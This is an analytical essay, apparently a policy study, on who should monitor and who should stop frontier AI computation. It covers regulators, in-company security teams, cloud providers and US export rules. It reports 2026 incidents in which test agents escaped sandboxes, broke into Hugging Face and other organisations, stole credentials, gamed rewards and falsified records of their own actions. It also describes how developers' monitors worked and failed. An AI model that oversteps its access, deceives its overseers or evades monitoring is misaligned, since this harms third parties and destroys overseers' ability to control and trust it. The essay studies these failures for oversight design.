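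A later case shows that a regulator can hesitate to act on a known danger even when it has no duty to promote the industry. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks. The agency never issued the order and let the plant run until mid-February 2002. In March workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had delayed largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The agency's chairman disputed that conclusion.

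Separation also drew the opposite complaint, that an agency responsible only for safety has too little reason to consider the benefits lost through its caution. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. This history is a reason not to let a body that must help its national AI industry grow also monitor compute. It provides much less evidence about whether a body without that conflict should be able to stop computation as well as monitor it.

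### An investigator that cannot give orders

American aviation comes closer to separating the monitor from the controller. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot force anyone to adopt them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order repairs or ground an aircraft. The split is incomplete because the FAA also does its own monitoring, with its own inspectors and data.

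One well-known ignored warning dates from 1972. That June, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The crew managed to land. Within weeks, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a modified door lock and vents to protect the floor. The head of the FAA instead agreed with the manufacturer to deal with the door through voluntary service bulletins. In March 1974, the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

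Congress made the NTSB stronger without giving it the power to stop aircraft. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the board out of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, and required the department to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days. The department can still refuse a recommendation, but it has to leave a dated record of its refusal and reasons.

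Recommendations can still take years to have an effect. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in July 1996, killing 230 people, the NTSB urged the FAA to reduce flammable vapour in tanks. The FAA at first considered the available methods too expensive, and issued a rule only in July 2008, after its own engineers had developed a cheaper system. Some of that delay was reasonable, because the FAA has to weigh costs that the NTSB does not have to consider. The NTSB says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations, but that figure does not show how long adoption took.

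The benefit of a second watcher was clear after an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. Within six weeks the NTSB had found 15,214 occasions since October 2021 on which a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA already had access to such data and the power to close the helicopter route. The NTSB, which had no earlier decision about the route to defend, recommended closing part of it whenever aircraft were using certain runways, and the FAA quickly restricted the traffic.

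Other governments have both separated and combined such roles. Hiriart and colleagues recount that Canada's Department of Transport once set aviation safety rules, ran airports and investigated accidents, until worries about its independence led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. They also report that the US Department of Energy merged the office that gave safety guidance to its nuclear sites with the one that oversaw safety there. Based on their model, they doubt that the merger was wise.

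The NTSB usually works after the event, and it can spend a year on a report because the crashed aircraft will do no further harm. Someone watching a live AI agent may have less than an hour to decide whether to stop it, so the aviation model suits the review of past stops and missed warnings better than the decision to stop.

### Can two bodies fail together?

Two bodies offer little protection if they collude. These arguments assume that separated regulators will not, which Laffont calls their major weakness. Regulators who supervise each other are especially at risk of colluding, because each can repay the other's leniency. A cloud company should therefore not supervise its own auditor. Hiding each watcher's findings from the other until both have reported would also help, because the saving in the bribery example depends on that secrecy.

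An industry can also capture two bodies that have no contact with each other. If an agency's officials and an auditor's staff both hope to work for AI developers, both have a reason to be lenient. De Chiara and Schwarz find that allowing such jobs depending on what the regulator reported is usually more efficient than banning them. Different sources of funding and randomly chosen outside auditors would reduce the shared dependence further, though they cannot remove it in a field where a few companies employ many of the experts.

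Adding officials may even increase corruption. Hiriart and colleagues cite a model by Shleifer and Vishny in which several officials each demand a bribe from the same firm and the total becomes excessive. They reply that the model treats the gains from bribery as fixed and leaves out what a government could do in response, such as rewarding honest reports. This reply is fair if the government does respond, but much weaker if the government is itself corrupt.

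A second watcher also costs money. In the bribery example, it saved $6 million per undeclared run. If one large job in 200 is an undeclared run, as in the earlier illustration, the saving averages $30,000 per large job. If a second watcher costs more than that per job, this saving alone does not justify having one.

Two bodies can blame each other for a failure, but the written exchange between the NTSB and the Department of Transportation makes this harder. A similar rule for compute would require the monitor to send a signed, timestamped warning and the controller to reply with reasons by a deadline, which would have to be hours rather than the 90 days the Department has. An investigator could then see whether the warning was too vague or the reply too slow.

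A monitor without any power may still be ignored, as the NTSB was over the DC-10's door. Publishing its warnings makes them politically harder to ignore, but that works slowly, and a public warning about a dangerous AI agent could also help an attacker. The short hold described earlier deals with the problem more directly, because the computation stays paused while the controller decides. But the hold also gives a dishonest monitor back some power to abuse, since even a 12-hour pause could hurt a rival the week it launches a product.

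## What happens when a developer's security team does both?

By default, a developer both watches its own computation and decides whether to stop it. Its staff read the logs from the clusters it uses and can end any job there. Outsiders usually learn of a problem only if the company tells them or the problem harms them, so there is normally little public evidence of how well the arrangement works. In 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic had put through security tests broke into other organisations' computers, and both companies published detailed accounts of what their staff had noticed, missed and stopped.

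### Who can end a job inside the company?

Within a single developer, one team may run an experiment, another may watch the alarms and a third may have to approve a stop, so slow handovers and conflicts of interest can reappear between departments. Suppose a research group is testing a new agent on 2,000 chips, and at three in the morning a security engineer sees it scanning the company's internal network. The engineer's options depend on rules that managers wrote in advance.

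If the research group keeps the logs, the engineer has to ask the people running the test for evidence against it. They may have recorded too little, or deleted old records to save storage. It is safer for the security team to decide what to record and to keep a copy that researchers can read but not change.

The engineer also needs a research director's permission to end the job. A director woken at 3 a.m. will weigh a possible danger against the certain loss of a night's work. The company could instead let the engineer stop the test at once and leave the director to argue for a restart at 9 a.m. At $2 per chip-hour, the six idle hours would cost $24,000. In the earlier model, waiting one hour on an alarm with a one-in-ten chance of being true cost $200,000 on average, even with the slower kind of harm. There is therefore a good case for letting engineers stop internal tests without asking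 first.

Whether the engineer will use that permission depends partly on who the security chief reports to. A chief who reports to the head of research gets budget and promotions from the person whose projects the security team interrupts. Reporting to the chief executive or the board reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it, because they also want the company to release its next model.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, response teams both investigate safety incidents and, if necessary, act to contain them. Above them, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders advises the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Other developers have similar hierarchies. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) places the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, at the top of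 Anthropic's hierarchy, and lists several internal councils at Google DeepMind. Such bodies can spend weeks deciding whether to release a model, but they are of little use in an overnight emergency.

Many large companies organise these duties by the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line is the managers who do the work and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists, such as security and compliance staff, who monitor and challenge the managers. The third is internal audit, which checks everyone else's work and reports to the board. At an AI developer, the research group would be the first line and the security team the second. A security team that can end a job on its own is both monitor and controller.

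Internal auditors would not stop anything, but they might review every alarm from the past three months to find out who dismissed it, on what grounds, and how long the job ran afterwards. That could expose a habit of dismissing alarms too easily, which nobody would notice from a single case. But the auditors are still employees, and the public may never hear what they found.

### The attack on Hugging Face

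In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test ran in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat.

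OpenAI's staff had already received warnings. Around 26 May, during earlier training runs, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it should not have had access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using an internal software server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

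The server failed late on 4 July under the agents' traffic. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, and the responders took it offline within hours. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or see its importance. Responders had found the board a week earlier, but the information had been lost between two groups in the company. OpenAI rebuilt the server, then restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July.

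Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before the developer did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI-assisted system that connected separate warning signs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the attackers' last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but it could not stop the agents at their source and did not know whose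 they were. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's next alarm came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By 14:43 agents had stolen credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Just before 16:00 they took control of an underlying machine. Responders began ending the runs at 17:37. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. That was how OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction based on a talk by the company.

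Making sure everything had stopped took longer still. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July they found one more version running and shut that down too.

### Three breaches that nobody saw at the time

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests had run in another company's environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April, so some of the breaches may have gone unnoticed for about three months.

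Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why. The company had watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated checks on only a sample of the transcripts after the tests had finished, when it was too late for even willing staff to stop them. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own tests, in which a Claude model with permitted internet access took unauthorised actions.

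| Event in 2026 | Who noticed | Who decided, and what | Time until a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning in OpenAI's network, 27 June | OpenAI's security tool | OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue | 8 days to a temporary stop, 22 days to a lasting one |
| Takeover of OpenAI's server, found on 5 July | OpenAI's responders, after the server failed | They took it offline; cyber tests resumed on 7 July | Same day |
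| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face's security team | It cut the agents off from its own systems | About 58 hours after they first extracted internal data |
| New activity in OpenAI's network, 19 July | OpenAI's security tool | OpenAI's responders ended the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Three breaches by Claude models, from April | Anthropic, searching old records in July | Anthropic paused its cyber tests | Up to about three months |

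### Failing to notice and failing to stop

Anthropic's three breaches are mainly evidence about detection, as is the week from 8 July, when OpenAI's agents were attacking another company and no alarm led OpenAI's staff to stop them. In these cases, nobody with the power to stop the computation knew there was anything to stop, so giving that power to someone else would not have helped.

On 27 June the alarm worked and people chose to carry on. That may have looked reasonable at the time, because a hacking test produces scanning and odd network traffic even when it is going well, so most alarms about it will be false. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In a milder case of the same problem, Anthropic's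 reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' warnings about flawed training exercises, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have.

A separate controller might not have done better on 27 June, because it would have depended on a report from on-call staff who thought the matter minor. A second watcher with its own view of the network would have had a better chance, for the same reasons as in the collusion models, although there is no sign of collusion here.

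The five and a half hours on 19 July are harder to classify, because responders may have spent most of that time working out what they were looking at. The alarm concerned unusual account activity, and OpenAI connected it to the ExploitGym runs only later. Whatever the reason for it, the delay weakens the main argument for a single party, which is speed. In the earlier model, the stop was instant. At $50 million an hour, a delay this long would allow about $278 million of harm, and an outside agency that answered within an hour would have been much faster.

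OpenAI has since changed what its staff should do when they are unsure whether an alarm is real. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alarms now page the safety, security and research teams together. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Paged staff may also end an experiment themselves, and OpenAI is building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

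The run on 27 June continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the new rule, it would have stopped unless somebody could show that it was harmless. If the notification and the decision had each taken 30 minutes, the same rule would have stopped the runs on 19 July by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets. However, the rule applies to OpenAI's new monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions, and that day's alarm came from a general security tool.

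OpenAI also says that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it says this in hindsight, knowing what to look for. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. For a job on 8,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $77,000 a day, and researchers will have other uses for the chips.

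Anthropic has automated more of the decision. When its new monitor detects a model trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly reaching the internet, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. As with the safety loops in chemical plants, stopping no longer depends on a tired employee who has a reason to let the job continue. This applies only to behaviour that the monitor detects.

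An agent may also have a reason to falsify either company's logs. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small-scale falsification.

### How willing were they to stop?

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it blocked ExploitGym altogether, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. According to its later post *Path to Astra*, it restarted that run on 28 August.

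On September 20, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI ended the run and announced another pause, which would cover all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, in which agents had probed US government websites.

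Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber tests too. It also halted its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, but some exercises were still awaiting review by a person or a better monitor.

These decisions cost money. A company that left 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would lose about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour, though it could usually find other work for many of them. Delaying a new model may cost more. So the record does not support the simplest objection to having one party both monitor and stop computation, which is that a developer will never stop its own work.

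But most of these pauses came after a public embarrassment, when continuing would also have hurt the developer. Decisions made in private are better evidence that a developer is willing to pause, and there are a few. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after seeing it learn to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the exercises as faulty. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered.

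We know about these cases only because the companies chose to publish them. Other cases may go unreported, either because staff ignored a danger and were lucky, so there was no victim to complain, or because they stopped a dangerous job within minutes and the company didn't think it worth announcing. Nobody can therefore calculate from the public record how often developers stop jobs when they should. The Hugging Face attack came to light partly because the victim was willing to publish and had good security, without which a smaller victim might never have noticed the attack.

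### Outsiders who can look

METR's investigation shows how much an outsider can learn when the developer sets the terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received over a thousand transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI set the questions and the dates, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

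OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside the scope of METR's review, so METR studied why the agents attacked but not why OpenAI's staff let the run continue on 27 June. The only public account of that decision is OpenAI's. METR also says that some judgement calls in the drafting were influenced by a worry that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms of the review and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has after a plane crash.

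METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what investigators would need, including complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved.

A more permanent arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access like an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Outsiders have usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion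 because it hopes to do the work itself, but the timing of the attack supports it, and the model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that the team's six members cannot audit a company of that size, and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

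Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture. By Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

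OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting a different commitment, the White House accord.

Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed that accord with President Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A board committee adds little at OpenAI, which already had one overseeing safety when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

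OpenAI has also called for safety cases before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Requiring one would extend the logic of the 30-minute rule to a whole training run, since the run could not continue until somebody had made the case for it. The strength of this check would depend on who has to accept the argument, because a developer whose own leadership does so is still assessing its own work.

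| Check | What the outsider can see | What the outsider can do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can | Advise; METR will also publish | METR's access began in October |
| Assessors at OpenAI | What each agreement allows | Advise | Four agreements signed in November |
| Auditor or evaluator under the accord | What the company opens to it | Advise | Voluntary; OpenAI counts its four agreements |
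| Safety case before training | The argument, if the developer shares it | Delay a run only if it must wait for the outsider's approval | A proposal that binds nobody |

In practice, these outsiders can watch and advise, but the developer decides whether to delay or stop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. An evaluator with access to the alarm records on 27 June could have asked why the run was continuing, but could not have paused it. The short hold described earlier would give evaluators that power if the company agreed in advance to freeze a job for 12 hours at their request. Even then, evaluators might hesitate to request a hold if the company could send them home.

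Evaluators also need employees who will tell them where to look. In October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, even an evaluator working inside the company might not hear about the next alarm that somebody dismisses.

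## What happens when the cloud provider does both?

A cloud provider that rents chips to a developer can stop the developer's jobs by suspending its account, without the developer's help. It also meters every hour of use for billing and knows who is paying. An evaluator inside the developer's offices can ask why a job is still running but cannot end it.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out how governments could use this position. They compared compute providers to banks, which governments already require to check customers' identities, keep records and block illicit payments, and to airlines, which governments require to refuse some passengers. Far fewer companies can host the largest AI jobs than can offer bank accounts, so a government would have fewer intermediaries to supervise.

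### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues proposed that providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Securing means protecting buildings, machines and networks so that nobody can steal a customer's model. Record keeping means storing information the provider mostly already has, such as how many chips a customer used and when, so that investigators can trace a job after an incident. Verifying takes more effort because the provider must check that customers are who they claim to be and that their jobs match what they declared. Enforcing means limiting or refusing compute to customers who break the rules.

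The provider acts as a monitor when it keeps records and verifies, and as a controller when it enforces. Heim and colleagues thought it crucial to keep verification and enforcement distinct. A government may have intelligence about a customer that metering could not reveal, and a violation the provider finds may call for a milder response than cutting the customer off. These are reasons to make the two decisions separately, though not necessarily to assign them to separate bodies. In their scheme, the provider could carry out both, following rules that a regulator had set beforehand.

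The provider would usually keep its records and give them to the government only if it suspected a violation or received a lawful request, though a regulator might require it to report very large training runs immediately.

### What the meters reveal

A provider can infer what type of work a job is and how much compute it uses without reading the customer's code. Some of the evidence is easier to fake than the rest. Customers can lie about their names and addresses, but they can hardly falsify the billing records, because the provider creates those. They can distort the readings of power use, network traffic and chip activity by rewriting their software, but this will probably slow the job down.

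A frontier training run in 2024 would have used tens of thousands of chips on a fast network. The chips would have worked at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data with each other in regular patterns and sending little to the outside world. A model answering the public's questions, by contrast, has steady outside traffic and does more work in the daytime than at night. In six interviews with commercial providers, Heim and colleagues learned that many already measure chip use and network traffic to improve their services.

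They suggested that a provider ask customers to declare what a large job is for, then compare the declaration with the readings and have staff investigate doubtful cases. They warned that the 95% accuracy of the detection software described earlier might not carry over to commercial data centres, because its testers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware.

Estimating the amount of compute is a multiplication:

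chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation = total operations

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds, and utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. Heim and colleagues give the example of 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days, or 2,160 hours, at 34% utilisation. If each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, the total is:

60,000 × 2,160 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

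President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs, and this run would pass it after about 57 days.

The provider can get the number of chips and hours from the bill, but it has to estimate or measure utilisation. The bill alone shows only that the customer could have performed up to 4.7 × 10^26 operations. The total exceeds the threshold only if utilisation was above about 21%. Counters on the chips would narrow the range, but they can't show that all the work went into one model, so the provider couldn't rule out a customer's claim to have trained ten small ones.

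### From a slower job to a closed account

A provider can respond in steps. Before a job starts, it can refuse to rent out a large cluster until the customer proves it has notified the government. Once the job is running, the provider can reduce the number of chips it uses, end only that job or close the whole account. Heim and colleagues compare the milder measures to a bank delaying a suspicious payment while it makes enquiries.

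Slowing a job can be enough when the danger comes from its completion. Suppose the provider becomes suspicious of the 60,000-chip run on day 40, about 17 days before it would reach the threshold. If the provider cuts the customer to 6,000 chips and utilisation stays the same, the remaining work up to the threshold takes 167 days. This gives a reviewer five more months, and the customer keeps all its work so far. Slowing is not enough when an agent is already breaking into other people's computers, because the break-ins would continue at a slower rate.

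The provider's control is also imprecise. It can easily close an account, but it generally cannot stop a particular model, because it does not see which models its customer is running. If a customer runs a dangerous agent alongside a hospital's chatbot, the provider has to ask the customer which servers to switch off, or shut down both the agent and the chatbot.

### Jobs that a provider cannot judge

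Google and Meta act as their own compute providers because they run AI in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to them, so that a company could not avoid those duties by calling its work internal. This would close a legal gap, but it would not add a second party to watch the company, which would be in much the same position as the developers' security teams.

A customer can also train a model halfway on one cloud and finish it on another, much as bank customers break up a large deposit to avoid an automatic report. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer can compute as well as the total computation used, because a very fast cluster is suspicious even if the customer stops using it early. Providers could also share information about their customers, though they would be sharing it with competitors.

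Customers want confidentiality because their code and data may be worth more than the chips they rent. Providers promise not to look at either without permission, except when necessary to keep the machines working or obey the law. Some newer chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area where software can run without the provider seeing it. A customer could use it to prove one fact, such as that it had not used a certain dataset, while keeping the rest secret. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this for checking AI training in commercial data centres.

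Foreign customers also worry that a provider's government could demand whatever the provider sees. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used a foreign-intelligence law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. More monitoring by American providers would give these customers another reason to rent elsewhere.

### Landlord, shareholder and rival

At $2 per chip-hour, the 60,000-chip run would bring its provider about $259 million over 90 days. Stopping it on day 57 would cost the provider $95 million in rent, unless it found another customer for the chips.

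A provider that owns part of its customer can lose far more than rent when a run is stopped. Suppose the provider holds a tenth of a developer worth $200 billion, and losing the run would reduce the developer's value by 5%. The provider's stake would lose $1 billion, more than ten times the lost rent. Heim and colleagues pointed to the close financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic, and warned of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024, though its concern was competition.

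A provider that competes with its customer has the opposite temptation, to stop a job without cause. The monitoring data is also valuable to it, because the data shows when the customer started a large run and on how many chips. Google develops models and has a partnership to supply Anthropic with cloud services. An outsider could not easily predict whether a company in that position would be too lenient or too strict. Fear of losing customers would discourage a provider from stopping jobs without cause, but also from stopping jobs that should end.

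Heim and colleagues suggested spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, licences for the providers themselves and limits on the closest partnerships. Spot checks alone would require very large penalties here. If an auditor checks one job in five, only a penalty of about $5.5 billion would deter the provider with $1.1 billion at stake. Requiring the provider to sell its shares, or giving the decision to someone who holds none, would directly address most of the problem.

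The conflict is weakest when a stop is urgent and short. Pausing all 60,000 chips for an hour costs the provider $120,000 in rent, so it has little reason to hesitate, and it can carry out the pause alone. But its meters are poor at detecting the cases that need such a pause. An agent attacking a company may use only a few dozen chips, and its work looks much like any other inference. The provider can see large training runs much better, but these usually leave time for somebody else to decide, and the provider has the most money at stake in them. It therefore makes sense to let the provider impose a short emergency hold when a victim or developer raises the alarm, and to have it report large training runs to an outside decision-maker.

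### From checking foreign customers to licensing rented chips

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud companies, modelled on those for banks. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report foreigners who trained very large models. The department could have required a provider to restrict an account, or customers from a whole country, but only in response to malicious hacking. According to Heim and colleagues, it would have had no explicit authority to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later. The rules did not cover American developers, who were to report their own training runs. The department had not finalised the rules when Biden left office in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI provisions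 on his first day back.

Attention then moved from dangerous models to Chinese companies. US export rules kept these companies from buying the most advanced chips but appeared to let them rent the same chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers as data centres there served Chinese customers. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, warned suppliers about these rentals. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that selling chips to a provider that trains models for Chinese companies would count as a red flag for possible military use.

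BIS went much further with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. If a data centre starts serving such a company only after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs the licence. Operators that were already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

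The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the film studio's rate of useful work, 750 chips would need more than a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than those the AI laws mainly target.

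The threshold measures capacity, not total operations, so moving a job from one provider to the next does not help a customer train faster. Using 700 chips in each of two data centres at once might help, but the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources and work as a whole. Inference is easier to divide because separate copies of a model do not need to communicate.

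The rule depends on who the customer is and hardly on what it does with the chips. If the studio had a Chinese parent company and rented its 8,000 chips in Malaysia, its provider would need a licence even if the studio really was rendering video. If the parent were French, the rule would not restrict the same rental, however dangerous the model the studio trained. The main exception based on use is for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

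Data centres have to check who owns or controls their customers, and chip suppliers have to check the data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centres' checks. If a data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These rules give the supplier legal reasons to act as a second watcher, although it also earns money from the sale.

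NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia has told buyers it will not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. Under that policy, a buyer with 10,000 H100s could rent 5,000 of them to Chinese firms, more than six times as many as the BIS rule allows without a licence.

BIS can refuse a licence, but it cannot switch off chips in a foreign data centre, so the operator has to end the service itself. If it doesn't, it could face "future export restrictions" under the rule, which would block new chips but leave the installed ones running. Even stopping sales can take time. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based provider suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to The Korea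 Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

The legal basis of the rule is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider does not ship anything to the customer. WilmerHale notes that the agency had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now maintains that its older rules already covered some of these rentals, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

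The Remote Access Security Act would extend export-control powers to the use of chips over a network. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced it in 2025 and the House passed it, but the Senate has not. In December, congressional leaders approved three chip bills for the annual defence package, but not this one. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* lists the three as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act (on tracking where chips are) and the Match Act. Unless the Senate acts before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the Remote Access Security Act again.

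| Measure | Who must watch | Who must report | Who may cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer proposal, January 2024 (never in force under Biden) | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | The same companies, on foreign customers' large training runs | The provider, on the Commerce Department's instruction, in hacking cases |
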